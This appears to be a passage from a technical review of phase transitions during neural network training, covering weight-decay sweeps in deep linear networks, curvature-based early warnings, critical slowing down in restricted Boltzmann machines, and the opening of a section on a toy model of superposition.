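A neural network can meet the conditions that make deterministic annealing predictable if it is simple enough to analyse and weight decay takes the place of temperature. Weight decay adds b times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. The network that minimises this total loss has all its weights at zero and ignores its input when b is very large, but fits the data when b is small. We can find the intermediate value at which learning begins by sweeping over b.

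Researchers have solved deep linear networks exactly. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, without the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between layers. A network with n weight matrices has n − 1 hidden layers. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss surface is more complicated because the weights of different layers multiply one another. This is enough to produce a curvature that falls to zero, a jump in a derivative of the lowest loss, and a second minimum that becomes lower than the first.

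### How depth sets the order of the transition

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, treat the lowest attainable loss as the free energy at zero temperature. They look for the lowest-order derivative of this loss with respect to b that jumps, and prove that its order depends on depth for networks with a single output.

| Hidden layers | Behaviour of the lowest loss as b changes | Where |
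|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear regression) | Smooth, no transition | – |
| 1 | The second derivative jumps (second-order) | b = length of the vector of covariances between inputs and output |
| 2 or more | The slope jumps (first-order) | Some positive b, for which they have no formula |
| Infinitely many | The loss itself jumps | b = 0 |

A simplified version with one number s for every weight shows why. Let h be the covariance between input and output, which measures the strength of the signal, and let k be the variance of the input. In linear regression with weight decay of strength b, the loss is kw² − 2hw + bw² plus a constant, and the best weight is w = h/(k + b). This weight shrinks as b grows but never reaches zero, so there is no point at which learning starts.

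With one hidden layer, the output depends on the product of two weights, s². The signal then lowers the loss by 2hs² and weight decay raises it by 2bs², so moving s slightly away from 0 lowers the loss if b < h and raises it if b > h. With two hidden layers, the signal term becomes 2hs³ and the penalty 3bs². For small enough s, the penalty is larger however strong the signal is. The untrained state s = 0 is therefore a local minimum at every positive b, and the network can reach a better minimum only by crossing a barrier.

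Another of their theorems, which also covers nonlinear networks, shows that the lowest loss at any finite depth cannot jump as b changes. This is because, for fixed weights, a small change in b changes the loss by only that amount times the sum of the squared weights. If the measured loss does jump during a sweep, at least one of the networks on either side of the jump was probably stuck in a minimum that was not the lowest.

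Ziyin and Ueda's experiments agree with the theorems. Linear regression showed no transition. A linear network with one hidden layer stopped learning at b of about 0.45, close to the predicted value. Below that point, the size of its weights grew as the square root of the distance from it. A network with two hidden layers changed abruptly at b of about 0.15. Networks with the nonlinear function tanh between layers showed the same two orders of transition. For the deeper tanh network, Ziyin and Ueda trained from three scales of starting weights and kept the lowest loss, because a single run could get stuck. The theory may not apply to networks using ReLU, a common nonlinear function with a corner at zero, because their loss is not differentiable in the untrained state.

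### One hidden layer: a warning from both sides

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extend the analysis to any number of outputs and derive the Hessian at the minima. For a linear network, the data matter only through two matrices: the covariance of the inputs with one another and their covariance with the outputs. The second matrix breaks down into separate patterns, each linking one direction of the input to one direction of the output. The singular value h of a pattern measures the strength of the link. If the input directions of the patterns are also the principal axes of the inputs, the loss is a constant plus a sum of independent terms, one for each pattern:

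L(s) = k s^(2n) − 2h s^n + n b s².

Here k is the variance of the input along the pattern's direction, and s is the singular value that each of the n weight matrices has for this pattern. The network reproduces the pattern with strength s^n, which is zero when s is zero, so s is the order parameter.

For one hidden layer and k = 1 the formula becomes

L(s) = s⁴ + 2(b − h) s²,

which is the untilted potential from the background section with a = 2(b − h). While b is above h, the only minimum is at s = 0. The eigenvalue of the Hessian along this pattern is 2(b − h), so it falls in a straight line as b falls and vanishes at b = h. (The second derivative of L(s) itself is twice as large, because a change in s moves weights in both layers.) Below h the minimum lies at

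s = √(h − b),

so the order parameter grows as the square root of the distance from the transition. The curvature at this new minimum is 4(h − b). A researcher who starts with a trained network and raises b will therefore also see a curvature fall to zero at b = h.

The lowest loss is constant when b is above h, and is lower than that constant by (h − b)² when b is below h. Its second derivative with respect to b jumps from −2 to 0 as b rises through h, which is too late to serve as a warning.

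Critical slowing down can be calculated exactly as well. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

ds/dt = −2(b − h) s − 2s³,

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Above the transition, a small s shrinks exponentially at the rate 2(b − h). At b = h only the cubic term is left, and the solution is

s(t) = s(0) / √(1 + 4 s(0)² t),

which decays only as 1/√t. Starting from s = 0.5, the network needs 99 units of time to bring s down to 0.05 and 9,999 to bring it down to 0.005. With b just 0.1 above h, it needs about 8 and 20.

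Ladewig and colleagues use three patterns with strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 as their main example. A network with one hidden layer learns them one after another as b falls.

| Weight decay b | Strength s² of pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Curvature along the next pattern to be learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
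| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 | – |

Each transition has its own curvature, which falls linearly to zero as the transition approaches, so extrapolation predicts the transition point exactly. At b = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the curvature along the second pattern is 0.7 and 0.3, and the line through these two values reaches zero at b = 0.55. The singular values of the input–output covariance also give all three transition points in advance, without a network, just as the covariance of the data gives the first split of a cluster.

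After the first transition, only the curvature of the Hessian along a pattern that the network has not yet learned can give warning of later transitions. The smallest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian is no use for this because it stays at zero. Rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves the output of a linear network unchanged, and once the network has learned something, these rotations are flat directions of the surface. In a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, 2 of the 18 curvatures are exactly zero after the first transition and 3 after the second.

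### Two hidden layers: competing minima

With two hidden layers and k = 1 the loss for one pattern is

L(s) = s⁶ − 2h s³ + 3b s².

Its slope is zero at s = 0 and wherever b = hs − s⁴. The expression hs − s⁴ is largest at s³ = h/4. For h = 0.95, this is s = 0.62, where the expression equals 0.441. If b is greater than 0.441, the equation has no solution and the untrained state is the only minimum. If b is less than 0.441, the equation has two positive solutions. The larger is a second minimum, where the network has learned the pattern, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between the two minima.

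When the second minimum first appears, its loss is higher than that of the untrained state. Substituting b = hs − s⁴ into L(s) gives its loss relative to the untrained state, s³(h − 2s³), which is negative when s³ exceeds h/2. The two losses are equal at s = 0.78 and b = 0.371, and the second minimum has the lower loss when b is smaller. As b rises past 0.371, the slope of the lowest loss with respect to b, which equals 3s², drops from 1.83 to zero, and the strength with which the best network reproduces the pattern drops from 0.475 to zero.

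The curvature of the untrained state is 2b. The curvature of the trained state, along the direction that changes s, is 6s⁴ − 2b. The barrier heights follow from L(s).

| Weight decay b | s in the trained state | Curvature, trained state | Curvature, untrained state | Barrier out of the trained state | Barrier out of the untrained state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 4.59 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.001 |
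| 0.20 | 0.90 | 3.53 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.009 |
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 2.39 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.031 |
| 0.371 | 0.78 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.111 |
| 0.441 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.113 |

As b rises, the curvature of the trained state falls to zero at the spinodal, b = 0.441. One can forecast the spinodal from this decline, but less exactly than with one hidden layer. A straight line through the curvatures at b = 0.2 and 0.3 reaches zero too late, at 0.51, while a line through their squares reaches zero too early, at 0.385. With measurements at b = 0.371 and 0.42, the two methods give 0.46 and 0.434, which are closer to the true value but still on either side of it.

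The curvature of the untrained state is 2b, so it declines at a constant rate as b falls past 0.441 and 0.371. This decline could mislead an observer, because halving b from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the curvature from 1.2 to 0.6, which under constant noise doubles both the variance and the relaxation time. But the curvature doesn't depend on h, so the same decline occurs when the outputs are pure noise and there is nothing to learn. An alarm based on it would go off in every negative run.

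The other two patterns in the example behave the same way. For h = 0.55, the trained state appears at b = 0.213 and becomes the better one at 0.179. For h = 0.3, the values are 0.095 and 0.080. Ladewig and colleagues also give formulas for any depth. In very deep networks, the trained state appears near b = h²/4k but becomes the better one only near h²/nk, so the range in which the untrained state is better but a trained network can persist takes up a growing share of the total as layers are added.

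### Direction and noise

The order of the transition alone therefore doesn't show whether a warning exists. Curvature vanishes in networks with one hidden layer whether b increases or decreases, but in networks with two, whether it vanishes depends on the direction in which b changes and on the noise.

Without noise, a trained network stays in its minimum as b rises past 0.371 and loses its pattern at 0.441, after a clear decline in curvature. When b falls, an untrained network stays at s = 0 as long as b is positive, even though a better minimum exists once b is below 0.371. Lowering weight decay after it has erased the pattern therefore doesn't bring the pattern back, which is an extreme form of hysteresis.

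Noise makes jumps possible in both directions. At a noise temperature of 0.01, raising b from 0.371 to 0.42 lowers the barrier enough to shorten a trained network's typical wait for a jump by a factor of about 160. The curvature at the trained state falls by only half over the same range, so the network will often lose the pattern when the variance has just doubled. In the other direction, the barrier out of the untrained state is close to b³/h² for small b. At b = 0.2 it is already slightly smaller than the noise temperature, so the network would escape around there. Unlike the curvature, this barrier's height depends on the signal, but an observer can't measure it from small fluctuations around s = 0.

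These estimates assume noise of constant strength, but in real training the noise depends on the weights. In a linear network, the gradient for each layer contains the product of the weights in all the other layers. If those weights are zero along some pattern, every batch of data gives a zero gradient there, so choosing batches at random adds no noise along that pattern. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, prove that under weight decay, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training on random batches, has a positive probability of jumping from a minimum with more learned patterns to one with fewer, and zero probability of jumping back. They also argue that approximating SGD by a continuous random process, the usual basis for calculating escape times, misses this asymmetry.

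Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, report jumps in the direction that Wang and Jacot rule out. They trained linear networks with two hidden layers on two patterns of strength 0.9 and 0.8. In a slow sweep of b, the error jumped at 0.42 and 0.36, close to the spinodals of 0.411 and 0.351 that the formula gives. They then trapped networks in a state with only one learned pattern and continued training at a lower b. A trapped network took about 5,500 epochs to learn both patterns, compared with about 10 from a random start. They repeated the escape experiment at five learning rates, with 50 random seeds each. The logarithm of the average escape time rose almost exactly in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the theory of noisy escape predicts. However, they kept the batch size fixed at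 64, so the experiment tests only the dependence on learning rate.

However, they report two different values for the weight decay in the escape experiments. They give it as 0.32, but the caption to their escape curves gives 0.03. For a pattern of strength 0.8, the two minima have equal loss at b = 0.295. At 0.32, the state with one learned pattern has the lower loss, so the reported escape would lead to the worse minimum, while at 0.03 it would lead to the better one. Until someone repeats the experiment with clearly stated settings, the proof by Wang and Jacot is the stronger evidence for linear networks. It implies that a network trained by SGD alone can lose a pattern early but can't regain it. Noise added directly to the weights doesn't vanish at s = 0, and can carry a network over the barrier in either direction.

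### Tests on nonlinear networks

The formulas hold only for linear networks, but researchers have looked for the same transitions in nonlinear ones in several experiments. In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 15 units and the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, between layers. They used 10,000 samples from a Gaussian distribution with two inputs and one or two outputs. They raised weight decay in small steps, starting each network from the previous one's trained weights, so their sweep ran in the direction in which theory predicts a warning.

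At every step they recorded the error, the distance of the weights from zero, and two measures of the curvature of the error surface, which is the loss surface without the weight-decay term. The Gauss–Kronecker curvature is based on the product of all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and the Ricci scalar mainly on the sum of the products of all pairs of eigenvalues. Both include a correction for the slope of the surface.

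Networks with one output had a single transition, at which they stopped learning altogether, and networks with two outputs had two transitions. The error rose smoothly through the transitions in networks with one hidden layer and jumped in those with two, as Ziyin and Ueda's theorems require. The abstracts of the paper and its workshop version, Ersoy and Wiesner's *Exploring L2-Phase Transitions on Error Landscapes*, swap these two results, but the paper's main text has them right. Both curvature measures changed clearly at every transition. When the researchers instead started each network from fresh random weights, the transition to the untrained state moved to a lower weight decay, and near it some networks learned while others did not. This hysteresis is expected when two minima compete.

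It is unclear whether the curvature changed early enough to serve as a warning. Ersoy and Wiesner located the transitions with a change-point algorithm, which finds where a completed curve changes its behaviour. Their main claim is that the change points in curvature coincide with the transitions, which would leave no lead time. The curvature also changed as the networks approached the transitions, but the paper sets no alarm threshold and has no sweep without a transition for comparison. The measures are also not ideal as warnings. Steep directions dominate a sum over pairs, so one curvature shrinking to zero may hardly affect it. For the Gauss–Kronecker curvature, the researchers discarded every eigenvalue below 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the product from vanishing. Taken literally, this rule also removes negative eigenvalues and the eigenvalue whose approach to zero would be the warning.

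They also ran a sweep using a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The error and accuracy changed at five points, but they did not measure curvature there. In another experiment, they replaced weight decay with a penalty that pushed the network's internal representation towards random noise. They saw similar transitions but again did not measure curvature.

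Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, studied the digits in more detail, using two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid units. Three networks that started from different trained solutions went through the same five main transitions, at the same values of weight decay and the same distances from zero. At each transition, the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Raising the learning rate tenfold did not move the transitions. A higher learning rate adds noise, which should have moved the transitions to a lower weight decay if chance jumps had determined where they occurred, so these networks probably stayed in their minima until close to the spinodal.

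Ersoy and colleagues attribute the jumps to saddle points. In a space of many dimensions, the top of the barrier between two minima is a saddle. With weight decay, the curvature of the loss in every direction is that of the error surface plus 2b. A network can therefore rest where the error surface curves slightly downwards, as long as that curvature is above −2b. Where the error surface curves down more sharply, the loss can have no minimum, and the network has to jump across the whole region. At the edge of the region, the network's minimum merges with the saddle.

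This account suggests that the curvature of the error alone becomes negative before the curvature of the loss vanishes, giving an earlier sign. In the example with h = 0.95, the error's curvature along s is 6s⁴ − 4b. It passes through zero at b = 0.413, before the network loses the pattern at b = 0.441 but well after the minima exchange rank at b = 0.371.

Ersoy and colleagues looked for such a change of sign at the fourth of their five transitions. They chose a reference point between a trained network just before the transition and one just after it. They penalised the distance from this point instead of from zero, so that a growing penalty drew the network towards the saddle. Of the fifty largest eigenvalues of the error's Hessian, the first nine stayed well above zero and most of the others stayed close to zero. The fiftieth fell clearly below zero shortly before the transition.

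This is the only measurement in these experiments that shows a specific curvature changing before a jump in a nonlinear network. It is still far from a usable early warning, because the researchers had to know where the transition was before they could direct the network toward it. They examined a single transition and did not check how often the eigenvalue turns negative when no transition follows. Linear networks would give such false alarms constantly, because rotations of the hidden units are flat directions of the loss. The error surface must therefore have a curvature of −2b along these directions at every positive b for which the network has learned something. Sigmoid units lack this symmetry, but other directions could have negative curvature for reasons equally unrelated to a transition.

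Ladewig and colleagues compared their linear theory with nonlinear networks. On Gaussian data, 20 tanh networks with two hidden layers jumped at values of b close to those of the linear case. This is a weak test, since a linear network is the best possible predictor for such data. For the digit networks, they measured the effective rank of each weight matrix, roughly the number of patterns it carries. With strong weight decay, all layers had a similar effective rank, which jumped at the transitions. Below a weight decay of about 0.02, the layers' effective ranks diverged and the singular values no longer appeared suddenly. Linear theory thus describes how such a network begins to learn, but not the regime in which it fits the data well.

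### From the sweep to ordinary training

Even for linear networks, the exact formulas hold only when the patterns line up with the principal axes of the inputs. Otherwise, the patterns no longer behave independently, and the directions that the network learns rotate as b changes. For one hidden layer, Ladewig and colleagues show that the first transition still comes at the largest singular value of the input–output covariance, but they have no exact formula for the later ones. A finite sample also breaks the alignment slightly, and each sample has its own transition points, so the average over many samples is a smooth curve even though the transition in each network may be sharp. Forecasts from the data should therefore use the covariances of the actual training set.

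The larger difference is between a sweep and a single run, in which b is fixed and the starting weights largely decide the outcome. With two hidden layers and small b, the top of the barrier lies near s = b/h, which is about 0.105 for b = 0.1 and h = 0.95. A network learns the pattern if it starts with s above this value; otherwise s falls back to zero. In Ziyin and Ueda's experiments, starting weights with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.01 led to different minima over a wide range of weight decay.

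The minima in the sweep correspond to plateaus in a single run. As b goes to zero, the states in which a deep network has learned only its strongest patterns turn from minima into saddles. A network that starts with very small weights passes close to these saddles one after another, and its loss plateaus near each one. With one hidden layer, the curvature along the descent from such a saddle is −2h, so the Hessian shows both that there is another pattern to learn and how strong it is. With two or more hidden layers, the curvature along the next pattern is zero at the saddle and the descent appears only in higher derivatives, so one can't tell from the Hessian whether the plateau will end or the surface is simply flat.

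Ziyin and Ueda also followed individual runs that started at zero, with random noise added during gradient descent. All the networks with hidden layers spent a long time on a plateau. With one hidden layer, the loss then fell steadily. With more hidden layers, it rose slowly and then dropped sharply, which they interpret as the network climbing the barrier and escaping. The rise may not be a warning of the drop, because noise lifts the loss above the bottom of any well, including one that the network never leaves, and they report no run without an escape for comparison.

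## Restricted Boltzmann machines, where slowing down is measured during training

In most training runs the network never settles, which makes critical slowing down hard to observe. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a generative network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, largely avoids this problem. It produces examples by a random process that can settle while the weights barely change. The weights therefore act as a control parameter that changes slowly over a single training run, and researchers have directly measured how the random process slows down.

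### A network with its own temperature

The machine has two layers of units, each either on (1) or off (0). The visible units hold a data point, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units pick up patterns among them. Weights connect every visible unit to every hidden one, but never two units in the same layer. Each joint state of the visible units v and hidden units h has an energy

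E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢ Wᵢₐ hₐ − Σ pᵢ vᵢ − Σ qₐ hₐ,

where W is the weight matrix and p and q are biases, which make single units more or less likely to be on. The probability of a state is exp(−E)/Z, where Z adds up exp(−E) over all states.

This is the Boltzmann distribution of physics at temperature 1, and its free energy is −log Z. Temperature is part of the definition here, not an analogy for the noise in training. Multiplying all weights and biases by 2 is equivalent to halving the temperature, so weights that grow during training act like cooling. The free energy in this section is a surface over the states of the units, not over the weights. The weights determine its shape, and a transition occurs when its minima change.

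Training makes the data more probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one weight is

⟨vᵢhₐ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩model,

which compares how often two units are on together when the visible layer shows data with how often they are on together in the machine's own samples. The model average is too expensive to compute exactly in all but tiny machines, so training estimates it by Gibbs sampling. This draws the hidden units given the visible ones, then the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats. Many researchers use persistent chains, which continue after each weight update from the states they had reached before it.

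### Why the samples split

In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) start from a machine simple enough to solve. It has N visible units with values of ±1, one hidden unit with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1/N, and no biases. The data form two groups, one around a pattern ξ and the other around −ξ.

Suppose the weights already point along the pattern, so that wᵢ = wξᵢ. Let m be the average of ξᵢvᵢ over the units, which is 1 for a perfect copy of the pattern, −1 for its mirror image and near 0 for a random state. Summing over the hidden unit gives each visible state a weight of exp(Nw²m²/2), which favours order. But disordered states are far more numerous, and the number of states with overlap m is about exp(N(log 2 − m²/2 − m⁴/12)). Together these give a free energy per unit of

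f(m) = constant + (1 − w²) m²/2 + m⁴/12

for small m. This is the untilted potential from the background section again. The curvature at m = 0 is 1 − w², which vanishes at w = 1, and beyond that point the samples split into two groups.

The susceptibility χ is the response of the average overlap to a small push towards the pattern. It equals N times the variance of m, so before the transition

χ = 1/(1 − w²).

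The sampler slows down at the same rate. One round of Gibbs sampling multiplies the overlap m by w² and adds noise, so the correlation between overlaps in successive rounds is w² and the relaxation time is about 1/(1 − w²) rounds.

While w is small, the machine's samples contain almost no trace of the pattern, so the model term in the gradient is negligible and the weights grow exponentially along the pattern at rate M², where M is the typical size of the overlap in the data. If the data come from a magnet-like distribution with inverse temperature β, growth stops at w = √β. Such data form two groups only when β exceeds 1, so a machine that learns the two groups has to pass through w = 1.

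With more than one pattern, the same thing happens repeatedly. Bachtis and colleagues take two patterns with correlation κ, which together with their mirror images give four groups of data. The weights grow fastest along the sum of the patterns, and the samples first split into two groups in that direction. The weights grow more slowly along the difference, and this growth later splits each group in two. For tightly clustered data, the two growth rates are close to (1 + κ)/2 and (1 − κ)/2, so with κ = 0.5 the second split takes about three times as long as the first. The sum and difference are the principal components of the data, the directions in which they vary most, so the order of the splits is known before training, as in linear networks.

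### Measurements on images and genomes

In a full-size machine, the singular values of the weight matrix, one for each pattern, take the place of w. Changing the units' values from ±1 to 0 and 1 multiplies the threshold by four, so Bachtis and colleagues predict a transition whenever a singular value reaches 4, or somewhat later because of the biases. They tested this prediction on three data sets at several resolutions.

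| Data | Visible units | Hidden units | Fitted threshold for the first transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 196 to 3,136 | 250 to 4,000 | 4.45 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 2,025 to 16,384 | 125 to 1,000 | 4 |
| Human genome (presence of mutations) | 201 to 805 | 25 to 100 | 5.25 |

They used persistent chains with 100 sampling rounds per update. They then took about 1,000 saved models from each run, drew 1,000 samples from each, and computed the susceptibility along each singular direction. On the digits, the susceptibility of the first direction followed the predicted curve, 4/(w_c² − w²), with the threshold w_c as the only fitted parameter. In the larger machines it rose by several powers of ten. The next nine directions followed similar curves, each peaking when its own singular value came close to 4. On the genome data, the samples separated along the first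 direction as its singular value passed 4, and along the second as the second singular value grew.

Finite-size scaling gives stronger evidence that these are transitions and not just steep changes. At w = 1 only the m⁴ term confines m, so m is typically of order N^(−1/4) and χ = Nm² is of order √N. By the same reasoning, the peak should narrow as 1/√N. For a machine with two layers, N is the square root of the product of the numbers of visible and hidden units. N is 16 times larger for the largest digit machine than for the smallest, so the peak should be four times higher and four times narrower. When the researchers rescaled the curves by these predictions, the curves overlapped near the threshold, most closely for the largest machines. The sampler's relaxation time also grew as predicted, in inverse proportion to the remaining distance between w² and its threshold value.

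Bachtis and colleagues found no hysteresis along the path of training. They ran the sampler through the saved models from least to most trained and back, and obtained the same susceptibilities near the threshold both ways. Hysteresis did appear when they pushed a trained face model's samples back and forth along the first learned pattern. Past the threshold, the machine behaves like the tilted potential, and changing its biases could have the same effect as the push. In *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024) point out that changing a trained machine's temperature can also cause first-order transitions, even though the machine went through only continuous ones during training.

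On the genome data, the first two singular directions matched the data's principal components for a while, then drifted away as the machine learned better patterns. Forecasts based on the data's covariance are therefore most reliable for the first few transitions.

### Slow samples and a biased gradient

Slowing down also damages training, because the gradient depends on the samples. In the one-pattern model, 100 sampling rounds reduce the correlation with the old samples to 0.6 per cent when w² = 0.95, but only to 37 per cent when w² = 0.99. Samples that lag behind the weights contain too little of the pattern, so the model term in the gradient is too small and the weights keep growing when they should level off. Decelle and Furtlehner (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found that the sampler's mixing time, the time it takes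 for samples to become nearly independent of their starting point, increases during learning. Once it exceeds the number of rounds per update, training leaves equilibrium.

Near the threshold, the relaxation time grows only as a power of the machine's size. After the split, a sample has to cross a barrier to get from one group to the other. The barrier's height is proportional to N, so the crossing time grows exponentially with N. In the one-pattern model with 784 visible units, the exponential factor in the crossing time is about 190 at w² = 1.1 and 160 million at w² = 1.2. Kwon, Qin and colleagues (2024) proved a similar change for a machine with a single parameter in *A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. Its mixing time grows logarithmically with size on one side of a critical value, polynomially at that value and exponentially on the other side. Large weights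 alone don't cause exponential slowing. Feng, Guo and Yang (2026) prove in *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* that mixing stays fast when no weight or bias is negative and the non-zero weights stay above a fixed positive value. In that case, units that are on make other units more likely to be on, and there is no second group for the samples to reach.

Béreux and colleagues avoid the first transitions. They fit a simplified machine to at most four principal directions of the data, using a method that needs no slow sampling, and start ordinary training from there. This improved the fit on strongly clustered data, such as images of only the digits 0 and 1, but helped little with faces or the full set of digits, where the leading directions don't separate the data into isolated groups. The barriers between groups also remain after training. In the trained machines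 for clustered data, ordinary Gibbs sampling rarely crossed between groups in 10,000 steps, and the researchers estimate that it would need at least one to ten million steps to produce a fair sample.

*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues, 2026) solves a related model with only visible units, whose values can vary continuously on a sphere. The equations include the persistent sampler, so weights and samples evolve together. Below a critical rate of sampling per weight update, training cannot reach the right equilibrium and the finished model is biased. At rates not far above the critical one, the leading eigenvalue of the weight matrix overshoots and returns slowly, while sample quality improves and then deteriorates. Models of protein sequences trained with too little sampling showed the same overshoot.

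Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measured both the slowing and the training failure it causes. Their machine had only 10 visible and 100 hidden units, so they could compute the true likelihood and the exact gradient averages. They used one sampling round per update and tracked the second-largest eigenvalue of the sampler's transition matrix, which approaches 1 as the relaxation time grows and equals w² in the one-pattern model. Averaged over ten runs, the gradient errors grew, the likelihood fell, and the eigenvalue converged to 1 as training began to fail. They report no interval between the eigenvalue's convergence and the failure, so the result is evidence that slowing causes the failure but does not yet show that the eigenvalue can warn of it. Their remedy, which reduced the failures, passes samples up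 and down a stack of smaller machines, where they can move more freely.

The slowdown can also move from sampling to training. *Performance of machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo in sampling from simple statistical physics models* (2025) examines networks that learn to generate a physical system's states. At the system's critical temperature, training took longer by an extra factor of √N, the same factor by which critical slowing down delays an ordinary sampler.

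### The response as an alarm

Bachtis and colleagues computed the susceptibility after training, but they could have estimated it during training from the persistent chains. With the 500 chains they kept for images, the standard error of a variance is about 6 per cent if the chains are independent, so a doubling of the variance would be obvious. The table shows how early the doubling would occur in the one-pattern model, where w grows exponentially, assuming that w starts at 0.01 and reaches the threshold after 10,000 updates.

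| Weight w | Susceptibility | Updates left before the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1,500 |
| 0.71 | 2.0 | 740 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.995 | 100 | 11 |

An alarm set at twice the starting value would give a lead time of about 7 per cent of the training up to that point, and one set at ten times would give about 1 per cent. A larger machine has a higher peak, but the extra signal appears only in the last few updates.

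The weights allow an earlier forecast. The logarithm of w rises in a straight line, so measurements at w = 0.01 and w = 0.1 are enough to predict the crossing with half the run still to go. The forecast requires knowing the threshold, which varied from 4 to 5.25 in real machines. If growth stayed exponential, assuming 4 when the true value is 5.25 would make the predicted crossing about 600 updates too early in this example. That error is nearly as large as the lead time from a doubled susceptibility, so it is best to use the weights and the susceptibility together.

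False alarms are the larger problem. If the data come from the same magnet-like distribution at β = 0.9, they form a single group and no split occurs. The weight settles at √0.9, or about 0.95, and the susceptibility climbs to 10 and stays there. An alarm set at 2 would go off in every such run with β between 0.5 and 1. Bachtis and colleagues report no runs of this kind, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from their data. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) proposes a strong rise in susceptibility as a warning that a large connected cluster is about to appear or disappear in a network. The question of when to stop trusting the rise applies there too.

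The model that Tulinski and colleagues solve has another possible precursor. Noise in training gives the weight matrix a band of random eigenvalues between −2σ and 2σ. The data add a signal of strength

(c/b)(1 − exp(−bt/2)),

where c measures how much the data vary along their main direction, b is the weight decay and t is training time. When the signal exceeds σ, one eigenvalue leaves the band and its direction begins to align with the data. The samples can gather along that direction only once the signal exceeds 1. For c = 2, b = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the eigenvalue leaves the band at t = 0.53, and the samples cannot respond before t = 1.15. More than half the time to the transition is then still left, a much longer lead than the susceptibility gives.

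This precursor also occurs without a transition. If b is larger than c, the signal levels off below 1, and an eigenvalue can leave the band even though the samples never change. Tulinski and colleagues found something similar in strongly regularised models of protein sequences. The models' weights contained patterns aligned with the data, but these patterns hardly appeared in the sequences the models generated.

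## A toy model of superposition, where minima compete in the Bayesian free energy

In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the free energy is a function of the states of the units. The Bayesian free energy is defined over the weights, and the amount of training data acts as an inverse temperature. For most networks, nobody can calculate it. The toy model of superposition is small enough that researchers can list its competing minima, calculate the free energy of each, and predict the amount of data at which one minimum's free energy falls below another's. The prediction holds for Bayesian learning, but the evidence that it also holds for gradient descent is much weaker.

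### Six features in two dimensions

A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their representations overlap. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the toy model in 2022 to study this. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analyse a version that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

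output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W corresponds to one feature and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and b holds six biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In every example, exactly one feature is active, with a strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

An active feature leaks into every other feature whose arrow points partly the same way, and negative biases suppress the leaks. The best compromises arrange the arrows as regular polygons. In the square, four arrows are at right angles, so the network reconstructs four features perfectly and ignores two. Each ignored feature is active one time in six and adds 1/3 to the loss on average when it is active, so the two together give a loss of 2/18, or 0.111. In the hexagon, all six arrows have length 1.32 and all biases are −0.62. A feature of strength 1 comes out as 1.13 and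 adds 0.25 to each of its two neighbours, but the network ignores no feature and the loss is only 0.048.

In some variants, the bias of an ignored feature settles at 1/12, the feature's average value, so the network outputs a constant guess for that feature. In others, a corner of the square is dead, with a bias so negative that its output is always zero, which leaves three stored features. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of such solutions and proved that the gradient of the loss is zero at each.

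### What replaces curvature

Rotating all six arrows together leaves the output unchanged, so each polygon has a flat direction. The pentagon has three more because its sixth feature is ignored, so that feature's bias can be any sufficiently negative number and its arrow can be any short vector. The background section's formula for the free energy of a valley contains the logarithm of every curvature, so it breaks down when a curvature is zero. Leaving out the zero curvatures doesn't fix the formula, because a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ has zero curvature at the minimum but isn't flat.

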